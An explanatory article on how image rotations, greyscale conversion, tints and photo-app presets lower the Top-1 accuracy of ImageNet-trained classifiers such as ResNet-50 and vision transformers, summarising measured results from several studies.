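# How rotation and colour filters change the answers of ImageNet-trained image classifiers

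## What does it mean for a rotation or a colour filter to change a classifier's label?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "school bus" or "zebra". Since about 2012, the usual way to build one has been to train a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, on photographs that people have labelled. Such classifiers do well on new photographs that resemble the training set. They often do worse when someone turns a photograph on its side or tints it, although a person can usually still name the object.

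In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues examined the mistakes of GoogLeNet, the network that won that year's classification contest. They listed photo filters among the sources of error, and rotated images among the rarer ones. They thought both might be relatively easy to eliminate.

### Pixels, photographs and classes

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A 299 by 299 pixel image, a common input size, contains 268,203 numbers. These numbers are the network's only input, with no separate record of which way is up or what colour the light was.

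ImageNet is a database of photographs from the web, sorted by the nouns in WordNet, a dictionary-like resource. Most research uses the subset from its yearly contest, which has 1,000 classes and contains 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers collected the photographs by querying search engines with each category's name and synonyms, then repeating the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then confirmed that each photograph showed the intended category. A hand check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels.

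Each ImageNet photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows several objects. Some classes are broad, such as "toaster" and "volcano", but 120 are individual dog breeds. No class contains another, so there is no general "dog" class. Top-1 accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of images for which the classifier's highest-scoring label is correct.

### From scores to confidence

For each image the network computes one score per class, known as a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With $K$ classes and scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, class $k$ receives

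$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's label is the class with the largest score. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to that label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the same definition of confidence.

A hypothetical classifier with only two classes, teapot and crash helmet, receives a photograph of a teapot, first upright and then upside down.

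| Photograph | Teapot score | Helmet score | Teapot probability | Helmet probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upright | 8 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Upside down | 4.5 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

In the first row, $e^8 \approx 2981$ and $e^4 \approx 55$, and 2981 divided by their sum is 0.98. In the second, $e^7 \approx 1097$ and $e^{4.5} \approx 90$, which gives the helmet 0.92. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1, and a gap of 2.5 in the helmet's favour means odds of about 12 to 1. Moderate changes in both scores switched the output from one confident answer to another.

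The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the listed classes. There is no output for "something upside down" or "none of these", so the 0.92 reflects only how the helmet score compares with the teapot score, not how unusual the picture is. With the full 1,000 classes, the denominator has 1,000 terms. If the other 998 classes all had a score of 0, the same teapot and helmet scores would give confidences of 0.74 and 0.50, and the labels would stay the same. A classifier's confidence also need not match how often its answers are right. This match is called calibration, and Guo and colleagues found it poor in modern networks even on ordinary images.

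### Turning the picture

An in-plane rotation turns the flat picture about its centre, object and background together. Put the origin at the centre, and a rotation by the angle $\theta$ moves the pixel at $(u, v)$ to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix}$$

At 180 degrees the cosine is −1 and the sine is 0, so $(u, v)$ goes to $(-u, -v)$. That matrix splits into two flips:

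$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating a photograph by 180 degrees is the same as flipping it up-down and then left-right. The result is therefore the mirror image of the same photograph flipped only up-down. For most objects the two differ only slightly, but if you turn the page upside down, lettering reads normally in the rotated photograph and stays mirrored in the flipped one.

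Rotating a square picture by a quarter or half turn moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel's position, so nothing is lost. At other angles, pixels land between grid positions and the software has to interpolate. The picture's corners also leave the frame, and most programs fill the resulting empty triangles with black. A drop in accuracy at 30 degrees could therefore come from the missing corners and have little to do with the tilt. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested this by training networks on images with black borders wide enough that rotation cut nothing off, and found that rotation still lowered accuracy.

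Rotating an image is different from turning the object itself, which changes its 3D pose. Rotating a photograph of a car by 180 degrees puts the road at the top. A car that has rolled onto its roof also has its wheels in the air, but the road is still beneath it, the light still comes from above, and the camera may see the underside. A change of pose hides some surfaces and exposes others that no in-plane rotation could bring into view. It can also produce a view from which people could not name the object either.

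### Changing the colours

A colour filter applies the same rule to the red, green and blue values of every pixel, regardless of the pixel's position or neighbours. The simplest rule scales the channels. For example, halving the red value of a pixel from the skin of an orange changes it from (240, 140, 20) to (120, 140, 20), a dull olive.

A 3×3 matrix is more general, because each new channel can draw on all three old ones:

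$$\begin{pmatrix} R' \\ G' \\ B' \end{pmatrix} = M \begin{pmatrix} R \\ G \\ B \end{pmatrix}$$

Sepia tones and channel swaps are of this kind. Greyscale uses a matrix with three identical rows. With the common weights 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, the orange pixel becomes (156, 156, 156).

A hue shift works in other coordinates. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, convert each pixel to hue (its position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (the largest of the three channels, a measure of brightness). They then add the same amounts to every pixel:

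$$H' = (H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad S' = \mathrm{clip}(S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad V' = V$$

Hue wraps round because the colour wheel is a circle, while clipping keeps saturation between 0 and 1. A hue shift of one third, with saturation unchanged, turns the orange pixel into (20, 240, 140), a sea green. Photo-app presets usually combine a tint with a curve for brightness and contrast, which still applies the same rule to each pixel separately. A preset that also blurs the picture or darkens its corners falls outside this definition.

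Colour filters don't move shapes, but they can weaken their outlines. Two neighbouring regions that differ in colour but hardly in brightness may become nearly the same grey, so the edge between them disappears for people and networks alike.

### When a new label is a wrong label

A changed label counts against the classifier only if the old label still fits the picture. Hosseini and Poovendran write this as a pair of conditions on an image $x$ and its altered version $x^*$, where $F$ is the classifier and $\Omega$ is the human visual system:

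$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad \text{and} \quad F(x^*) \neq F(x)$$

A changed label counts as an error caused by the rotation or filter only if the classifier labelled the original image correctly. Sometimes the classifier is wrong on the original and right on the altered copy, and the overall change in accuracy subtracts these gains from the losses. A fall from 76 correct images in 100 to 68 may therefore mean eight correct labels lost, or fifteen lost and seven gained.

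Rotating an image rarely changes its correct label, since an upside-down dog is still a dog. A handwritten 6 does become a 9, but it is hard to think of an ImageNet class that behaves that way. Engstrom and colleagues still kept their rotations within 30 degrees so that the images would stay visually similar, though they acknowledged that visual similarity has no precise definition.

Colour is harder, since some ImageNet classes are partly defined by it, including red fox, grey fox, green snake, red wolf, indigo bunting and red wine. A glass of red wine tinted pale yellow looks like white wine, so a classifier that drops the label "red wine" is arguably right. A red fox in grey tones is less clear-cut, because someone who knows foxes can still recognise it by the white tip of its tail. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) tested GoogLeNet on greyscale copies of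 ImageNet photographs and concluded that colour remains necessary for classes such as green snakes, which are otherwise hard to tell from similar ones. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) also suggests that colour matters for such classes. After a program added colour to greyscale photographs, many of the classes on which a network's accuracy rose most had a colour in their name, including green snake, orange and goldfinch.

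GoogLeNet has a unit that responds to red objects and matters a great deal for the class "strawberry", and the 2017 study found that the network often mislabels greyscale and unripe strawberries. But unripe strawberries are still strawberries, even though they are green. A reasonable test is whether the category includes things of the new colour, or would include them if they existed. A single picture isn't enough to tell. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a human annotator who sees 13 example photographs of Kelpies, an Australian sheepdog, all with black coats, and wrongly rules out a brown one.

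Hosseini and Poovendran justify their condition by the "shape bias" of human vision, the tendency to name things by shape before colour. This is reasonable for CIFAR10, the set of small images they used, because none of its ten broad classes, such as ship, horse and truck, depends on colour. On ImageNet, the same random hue shift would sometimes change the correct label, so accuracy over all 1,000 classes would count some defensible answers as errors.

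Results for individual classes help to distinguish reasonable label changes from mistakes. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) swapped two colour channels in photographs that a network had classified correctly. After the swap, the network misclassified every photograph of a redbone, a hound with a red coat, and every photograph of a potpie, while zebra and electric fan were among the least affected classes. The redbone errors are understandable because the dog's red coat helps to identify it, but a potpie should still be recognised as one when its crust is green.

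Wrong colours affect people too. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) describes experiments in which people named correctly coloured pictures fastest, greyscale pictures more slowly, and wrongly coloured pictures slowest. A colour filter can therefore slow a person down even when they still give the right label.

How serious a changed label is also depends on the list of classes. If a classifier gives a tinted photograph of a Rottweiler 0.40 for Doberman and 0.35 for Rottweiler, its answer counts as an error under ImageNet's classes. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, grouped many of the fine classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and added up the softmax values within each. Under their scheme, the same output gives "dog" at least 0.75, so the answer is correct.

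### Average case and worst case

"Accuracy under rotation" can refer to two quite different numbers. Let $\Theta$ be the set of allowed transformations (angles, say), $T_\theta$ the transformation with setting $\theta$, and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the test images with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Then

$$A_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|\Theta|}\sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathbf{1}[F(T_\theta x_i) = y_i], \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathbf{1}[F(T_\theta x_i) = y_i]$$

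where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph correctly at 28 of 31 angles. That photograph adds 0.90 to the average-case sum and nothing to the worst-case sum. Tests that give every image the same transformation, such as a half turn, belong with the average case, since nobody picks the angle to suit the image.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, under random and worst-case rotations. Its Top-1 accuracy was 75.96% on unmodified photographs and 67.90% after one random rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. It was 44.98% when a photograph counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at all 31 angles tested. To approximate the full search with less computation, they also drew ten random transformations and kept the most damaging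 one. Worst-case accuracy can fall but not rise as more transformations are allowed, so the figure is hard to interpret without the range of angles.

### The difference from adversarial noise

A better-known way to fool a classifier is to add a faint pattern of noise to a photograph, so that the network gives it a wrong label with high confidence. The usual method looks for the smallest pattern $\delta$ for which $F(x + \delta) \neq F(x)$, often with a limit on how much any pixel value may change. It adjusts every pixel value separately, typically by following the gradient of the network's error, and the change is hard to see.

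A rotation has one adjustable number, and a change in hue and saturation has two. Anyone can see that the picture has changed, and the pixel values change a lot. Tilting a photograph of a white dog on dark grass, for example, turns many pixels from white to nearly black. Finding a setting that changes the label requires no knowledge of the network's internals. For a good share of ImageNet photographs, ten random tries at a small rotation and shift are enough. Gradient methods, which work so well for noise, do worse than those ten tries.

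Training a network to withstand pixel noise does not also protect it against rotations or colour changes. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained this way were, overall, no more robust to small rotations and shifts in position than ordinary ones. Hosseini and Poovendran found that changed colours fooled a noise-resistant CIFAR10 network almost as easily as an ordinary one.

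## How much accuracy does rotation cost?

Tilting the test photographs by 10 degrees lowers an ordinary ImageNet classifier's Top-1 accuracy by one or two percentage points. Turning them on their side or upside down lowers it by about 25 to 30. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) reports these drops for four publicly available pretrained networks. Two of them, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture in successive layers (50 and 152 of them, respectively). The other two, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, are vision transformers, which cut the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and relate the squares to one another.

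Maheshwari ran all 50,000 validation photographs through each network. On unaltered photographs, the two ResNets scored within 0.01 percentage points of their published accuracies, so a mistake in the set-up is unlikely. The table gives Top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Unaltered | 10° | 25° | 45° | 90° | Flipped up-down | Flipped left-right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
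| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 51.6 | 75.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 77.1 | 73.2 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 54.1 | 78.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 59.9 | 46.5 | 46.9 | 76.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 78.1 |

Turns in the opposite direction gave figures within half a percentage point of these. Rotation also lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring ones. For ResNet-50 at 90 degrees, it fell from 92.9% to 73.1%, so the correct label was outside the top five for more than a quarter of the photographs.

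Maheshwari also shifted the photographs. Shifting a photograph sideways by half its width pushes half of it out of the frame and lowers ResNet-50's accuracy to 47% or 48%, depending on the direction. A quarter turn lowers accuracy almost as much, even though it removes nothing from the picture.

Maheshwari was interested in how researchers compare networks. Papers often present a gain of a few points or less as progress, but a slight tilt can wipe out a gain of that size. The table only partly supports this. ResNet-152 stays ahead of ResNet-50 at every angle, but ViT-B/16 leads ResNet-50 by half a point on upright photographs, is just behind it at 10 degrees, and trails it by three points at 90.

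### Upside down

Maheshwari did not test a 180-degree rotation, but the up-down flip is a close substitute. The two differ only by a left-right flip, which lowered no network's accuracy by more than 0.22 points, as expected given that standard ImageNet training includes mirrored copies of the photographs. ResNet-50 would therefore probably score about 52% on photographs rotated by 180 degrees.

In *Feature Lenses*, Li, Sui and colleagues (2020) found a consistent result by direct measurement. They rotated the same 50,000 photographs and classified them with ResNet-101, a network between Maheshwari's two ResNets in size. Its accuracy fell from 76.7% on upright photographs to 51.1% at 90 degrees, 51.1% at 180 and 50.9% at 270. At least a third of the photographs that the network classified correctly when upright must therefore have been misclassified when upside down, and the share is higher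 if rotation also changed some wrong labels to right ones. But random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right only 0.1% of the time, so a good deal of what the network learned from upright photographs still works on inverted ones.

A half turn lowers accuracy no more than a quarter turn does, and neither is the worst angle. In *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation*, Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber (2023) tested nine networks at 2-degree steps around the full circle. The convolutional networks did worst at 135 and 225 degrees, plausibly because quarter and half turns keep horizontal and vertical edges horizontal or vertical, while a diagonal turn leaves hardly any edges in a familiar direction. Over all angles, the nine networks averaged 50.1% accuracy, compared with 73.0% on upright photographs. ResNet-18, the smallest ResNet, kept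 62% of its upright accuracy, and ResNeXt-101, a large network, kept 73%.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how consistently upright the subjects are in the training photographs. Tuggener and colleagues repeated the test with networks they had trained on photographs of cars, and average accuracy fell from 86.7% to 16.5%. With cats and dogs it fell from 74.1% to 48.3%. Cars stand on their wheels in nearly every photograph, whereas pets lie down, curl up and tilt their heads. ImageNet contains both kinds of subject, so a loss of 25 points over the whole set is probably an average of large losses in some classes and very small ones in others.

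### The smallest change that alters the label

All these tests fix an angle and count the errors. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, had earlier turned the question round and looked for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's label on a given image. For an image $I$ and a classifier $f$, their invariance score is

$$\Delta(I; f) = \min_{\tau} \frac{d(e, \tau)}{\lVert I \rVert} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(I_\tau) \neq f(I)$$

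Here $\tau$ is a transformation, such as a rotation combined with a shift, $I_\tau$ is the transformed image, and $e$ is the transformation that changes nothing. Dividing by $\lVert I \rVert$, the overall size of the pixel values, makes scores comparable between bright and dark images. A higher score means the image has to change more before its label changes.

The difficult part is the distance $d$. Degrees of rotation and pixels of shift have no common unit, so one can't simply add them. Comparing the pixels of the original with those of the final image doesn't work either. Once an object has moved far enough that it no longer overlaps its old position, the pixel difference stops growing, and a short move counts the same as a long one. Fawzi and Frossard instead measure how much the picture changes along the way, as if someone were animating the transformation and adding up the differences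 between successive frames. The distance is the total for the shortest such path. For a pure rotation by an angle $\theta$ of up to half a turn, it is

$$d(e, \theta) = \int_0^{\theta} \left\lVert \frac{\partial I_t}{\partial t} \right\rVert dt$$

If nothing leaves the frame, a picture changes at the same rate at every angle as it turns, so the quantity inside the integral is constant. The distance is then the angle multiplied by that rate, which depends on the picture. The rate is high for a photograph full of fine detail and zero for a plain disc in the centre of the frame.

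To find the minimum distance, Manitest lays a grid over the possible settings, with steps of 9 degrees for rotation and half a pixel for shifts. Starting from the unchanged image, it runs the classifier at each setting in order of increasing distance and stops at the first one that changes the label. The classifier's overall score is the average of these minimum distances over many images.

The method showed that two classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in invariance, and that deeper convolutional networks are more invariant than shallow ones. It also showed that ordinary convolutional networks for natural images change their labels after slight combinations of rotation, shift and zoom. Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard as the first to fool networks with small rotations and shifts. Those tests used handwritten digits and small CIFAR10 pictures, not ImageNet.

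*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) later proposed a faster search called ManiFool and compared it with Manitest on 1,000 handwritten digits. Manitest was more accurate because it is guaranteed to find the smallest label-changing transformation on its grid. With grid steps of 9 degrees, however, it can skip a narrow range of angles at which the label changes.

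### The worst rotation within a range

Engstrom and colleagues, whose 2017 study appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2019, used a simpler measure, worst-case accuracy. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 24 pixels, a little under a tenth of the picture's width. With 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, a full search tries 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each photograph. The results for a standard ResNet-50 were:

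| Test | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered photographs | 75.96 |
| One random rotation | 67.90 |
| Worst of 31 rotations | 44.98 |
| One random rotation and shift | 63.39 |
| Rotation and shift found by following the gradient | 63.12 |
| Worst of 10 random rotations and shifts | 47.83 |
| Worst of all 775 rotations and shifts | 31.42 |

The 31 angles include zero, so a photograph that passes at every angle is also labelled correctly when upright. Of the photographs that ResNet-50 labels correctly when upright, it therefore mislabels 41% at one or more angles within 30 degrees. Allowing shifts as well raises the share to 59%.

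Gradient search starts at a random setting and changes the angle and the two shifts step by step, each time in the direction that most increases the network's loss. The loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a high loss means that the network is close to a mistake or already making one. Engstrom and colleagues allowed 200 steps per photograph, and the search reduced accuracy to 63.12%, hardly lower than after a single random rotation and shift.

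To find out why, they plotted the loss of individual photographs against the angle and the shift. The plots are full of separate peaks, many of them low. For example, a photograph's loss might have a small peak of 0.6 at 4 degrees and a larger one of 2.3 at −19 degrees. A search that starts at 7 degrees and moves toward higher loss stops at 4 degrees, because every small step from there lowers the loss. At that point the correct label still has a probability of 0.55, so the classifier gets the photograph right. At −19 degrees that probability is only 0.10, but the search would have to pass through angles with lower loss to get there.

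The same kind of search succeeds with pixel noise, where it can adjust hundreds of thousands of numbers and nearly always find one that still increases the loss. With only three numbers to adjust, it easily gets stuck. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the uneven loss landscape is such an obstacle because there are so few dimensions.

The angles at which the network misclassifies a photograph are just as irregular. Engstrom and colleagues marked them for 50 random ImageNet photographs, and a single photograph often had several separate ranges of them, with correct answers in between. Testing a classifier at 10 and 20 degrees is therefore a poor guide to its answer at 15 degrees. The network misclassifies most photographs at only a few settings, but it misclassifies a sizeable minority at a fifth of them or more. This is why average-case accuracy can look tolerable when worst-case accuracy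 is poor.

The bad settings are scattered over the whole range, so a few random tries have a good chance of hitting one. Ten tries found a wrong label for at least 37% of the photographs that ResNet-50 labels correctly when they are unaltered. An attacker only needs a way to submit pictures and read the labels, so keeping the network secret gives no protection. No try depends on the result of an earlier one, so the attacker can prepare all ten in advance. A cap on queries gives little protection unless it is stricter than ten per picture. Even the best defence in the study raised worst-case accuracy only to 56%.

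Engstrom and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, which is easier than forcing one particular label. The result still matters when nobody is attacking, because a crooked scan or a photo taken at a slant is in effect one random try.

### Empty corners and lost content

Rotation lowers accuracy even when a larger black canvas keeps the whole photograph in the frame. Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with this canvas. It scored 73.60% on unaltered pictures, 23.81% under the worst rotation and 15.38% under the worst combination of rotation and shift. Accuracy fell more than it did for photographs without the canvas, so cropping can't be the main cause.

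The black canvas may have introduced another problem, because the edge between photograph and canvas was always upright in training but tilted with the photograph at test time. The results for shifts alone suggest that this edge mattered. The worst shift reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 60.42%, but it reduced the accuracy of the network with the black canvas to 28.03%, even though no content was lost. The canvas test therefore rules out one explanation, but it doesn't prove that the tilt of the object causes the entire drop in accuracy.

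In another test, run only on CIFAR10's 32-by-32-pixel images, Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty areas with a mirror image of the adjoining part of the picture. The standard network scored 92.62% on unaltered images. Under a random rotation and shift, it scored 60.76% with black filling and 66.42% with mirrored filling, so the black filling accounted for about 6 of the 32 points lost. In the worst case, accuracy was lower with mirrored filling (5.37%) than with black (8.08%).

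For ImageNet, Tuggener and colleagues covered the corners of every photograph, in both training and testing, so that only a central disc remained visible. Rotating the disc neither removes content nor creates a new edge. Their ResNet-50 scored 76.8% on upright photographs, about the same as Maheshwari's ResNet-50 on uncovered photographs, which suggests that the corners contribute little to the network's accuracy. Its average over all angles was still only 53.7%.

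Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, avoid black borders by tiling copies of the photograph into a large mosaic, transforming the mosaic, and cutting a piece of the original size from its centre. The areas that would have been black then contain natural image content from neighbouring copies.

Rotating an image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees loses no pixels, so the 25-point drop in accuracy that Li and colleagues measured at those angles has to come from the new orientation.

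At other angles, interpolation might still cause errors by leaving traces in the image. To check this, Tuggener and colleagues printed seven ImageNet photographs, turned the prints in steps of 30 degrees and photographed each one at all twelve angles. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 57% of the 84 new pictures correctly. It recognised a bell only when it was upright, but mislabelled a dog only between 150 and 240 degrees. When a program straightened the pictures first, accuracy rose to 96%, so printing and rephotographing had done little damage. Seven photographs are too few for a reliable percentage, but they show that the errors don't depend on digital rotation.

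### Figures from 2026

More recent versions of these networks lose less accuracy under moderate rotation. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (Rahman, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the ImageNet accuracy of three widely used networks under random rotation, measured as a baseline for its own method. One of them, DINOv2-Base, is a vision transformer first trained on a much larger collection of unlabelled images. Each column below gives Top-1 accuracy in per cent when the angle is drawn at random from a range on either side of upright.

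| Network | Unaltered | Up to 15° | Up to 30° | Up to 45° | Up to 60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 70.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 72.7 |
| DINOv2-Base | 84.3 | 83.6 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 80.4 |

Engstrom and colleagues found that ResNet-50 lost 8.1 points of accuracy under random rotations of up to 30 degrees. In the 2026 figures, the same design loses 2.8 points over the same range, so the difference must come from how people trained or tested it. Training methods for ResNet-50 have improved since 2017. Rahman and colleagues also fine-tuned released models on ImageNet, meaning that they trained them a little further. Any rotated photographs in that extra training would have reduced the drop in accuracy, so the two figures are not a clean measure of progress.

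ViT-B/16 loses more accuracy than ResNet-50 in every column, as it did at every angle in Maheshwari's tests. It leads ResNet-50 by nearly four points on upright photographs, but by two when the rotations reach 60 degrees. DINOv2-Base loses the least, which fits the idea that more varied training images help. They may help less with other changes of viewpoint, because *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that the best networks did better when the picture was rotated than when the object was turned in depth.

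Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis note in *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) that mainstream image networks rarely have tolerance to rotation built into their design, so it still has to come mostly from training. Rahman and colleagues used random angles of up to 60 degrees. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy the same three networks would lose on upside-down photographs, or how many of the networks' correct answers would remain correct if the angle were chosen to cause errors.

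## How much accuracy does a colour filter cost?

A mild photo-app preset lowers an ImageNet classifier's Top-1 accuracy by about five percentage points, and converting the photographs to greyscale lowers it by eleven or more. Both reduce accuracy much less than turning the photographs upside down does, but the strongest presets and tints reduce it about as much or more. These filters apply the same change to every photograph, whereas a program that searches for the most damaging colours for each photograph can change the classifier's label about nine times in ten.

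### Removing the colour

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, found that converting the ImageNet validation photographs to greyscale lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from 73.9% to 62.4%. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, found a similar loss with Inception-v3, another convolutional network. Its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 79.5% on images from a 2017 contest that used ImageNet's classes. They left the least colourful images out of their attack experiments, and if they also left them out of this test, the loss would be larger than on an ordinary sample.

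The loss varies widely across classes. When *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* tested GoogLeNet on greyscale photographs, accuracy fell by 67% for prepared dishes, 60% for fruits and 43% for vegetables. It fell by 3% for wheeled vehicles and for structures, by 1% for measuring instruments, and not at all for seats or electronic equipment. These manufactured things vary a lot in colour across the training photographs, so colour was little help in recognising them, whereas the colour of lemons or broccoli barely changes from one photograph to the next.

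This also helps explain why some studies report hardly any loss. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) used 16 everyday categories in place of the 1,000 classes, and three networks lost 4.81% on average, against 1.88% for people. None of the 16 categories is a food. With such broad categories, confusing two similar birds or dogs also doesn't count as an error, and colour often decides the answer in those cases.

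*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) also used 16 categories. It started with 88 networks and dropped the 12, including AlexNet, that scored below 50% on greyscale photographs with four fifths of their contrast removed. It reports only a very small change in accuracy for the remaining 76 pretrained networks, even on these low-contrast photographs, but the exclusions had left only networks that cope well with such pictures.

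Wrong colours reduce accuracy more than missing ones. In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, networks scored highest on normally coloured pictures, lower on greyscale ones and lowest on wrongly coloured ones. A wrong colour, such as blue on a strawberry, gives misleading information about the object, while greyscale only removes information.

### Tints and hue rotations

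In *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) laid a uniform colour over each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with the transparency set to 0.4. They used 27 colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to 0, 127 or 255. If 0.4 is the overlay's share of the mix, a magenta overlay turns an orange pixel (240, 140, 20) into a strong pink (246, 84, 114).

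An overlay like this also reduces contrast, because it moves every pixel towards the same colour. The mid-grey overlay is a useful control because it reduces contrast just as much without adding a tint. The table gives Top-1 accuracy in per cent for four of the six networks tested. DenseNet is a convolutional network from 2016, and AlexNet is the one that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

| Overlay | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
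| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.8 | 82.1 | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Mid-grey | 81.9 | 80.8 | 74.9 | 60.6 |
| Blue | 65.0 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 22.5 |
| Red | 62.8 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 24.6 |
| Yellow | 63.8 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 23.4 |
| Cyan | 63.4 | 64.5 | 64.0 | 18.5 |
| Green | 51.7 | 62.7 | 66.4 | 11.6 |
| Magenta | 49.3 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 12.1 |

ResNet-50 lost 4 percentage points under the grey film and 37 under the magenta one, so most of the loss under magenta comes from the tint. The absolute scores may be inflated, because ResNet-50 started at 86% but normally scores about 76% on validation photographs. This suggests that the sample included photographs the networks had seen in training.

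In Hu and Shi's figures, DenseNet beat ResNet-50 under all six tints in the table and under several weaker ones, so the figures don't support their conclusion that the ResNet design held up best. GoogLeNet was the best of the six networks under green and magenta, even though it had the second-lowest score on unaltered photographs.

They also noticed how harmful green was, and suggested that the training photographs contain so much green that adding more leads to mistakes. This doesn't explain magenta, which contains no green but was one of the two worst colours for every network except GoogLeNet. Another possibility is that the networks were trained on some tints and not others. Daylight and lamps vary mostly between bluish and yellowish, so ordinary photographs often have a blue or yellow cast and seldom a strong green or magenta one. As far as the published figures show, nobody has tested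 this on these networks.

A hue shift, also called a hue rotation, keeps the picture colourful but makes most of its colours wrong. Kihara and colleagues rotated the hue of whole photographs by a range of fixed angles and found that their ResNet-34 lost accuracy sharply at some angles. These recent results don't settle how today's largest models respond, because ResNet-34 is a 2015 design.

### Photo-app presets

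Preset filters are closer to how people edit their photographs. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization*, applied 20 of Instagram's 40 presets to every ImageNet photograph and called the result ImageNet-Instagram. A standard ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy fell from 76.13% on the original validation photographs to an average of 67.2% over the 20 filtered sets, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.6%.

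The Toaster filter lowered accuracy by 29.03 points and Gotham by 21.13. Wu and colleagues call Toaster and Lord Kelvin the two most challenging of the 20 filters. Accuracy averaged 62.4% over the ten most damaging filters, so the other ten must have averaged about 72%, a loss of only four points. Wu and colleagues were surprised that "1977", which changes the colours only slightly, still lowered accuracy by about 5%.

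Few of these presets are pure colour filters. Wu and colleagues describe them as combinations of brightness curves, blending modes and hue changes. Amaro brightens the centre of the picture and darkens the border, so its effect on a pixel depends on the pixel's position. Gotham and Willow remove the colour. *Automatic Photo Adjustment Using Deep Neural Networks* (2014) describes Lo-Fi as raising contrast and bringing out warm tones, Rise as adding a golden glow, and Hudson as casting a cool light. Neither description mentions blur.

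The accuracy lost under a preset therefore doesn't measure how much colour matters. ResNet-50 lost 21 points under Gotham, while ResNet-34 lost less than 12 under plain greyscale. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that Gotham's other changes cause a good part of the loss.

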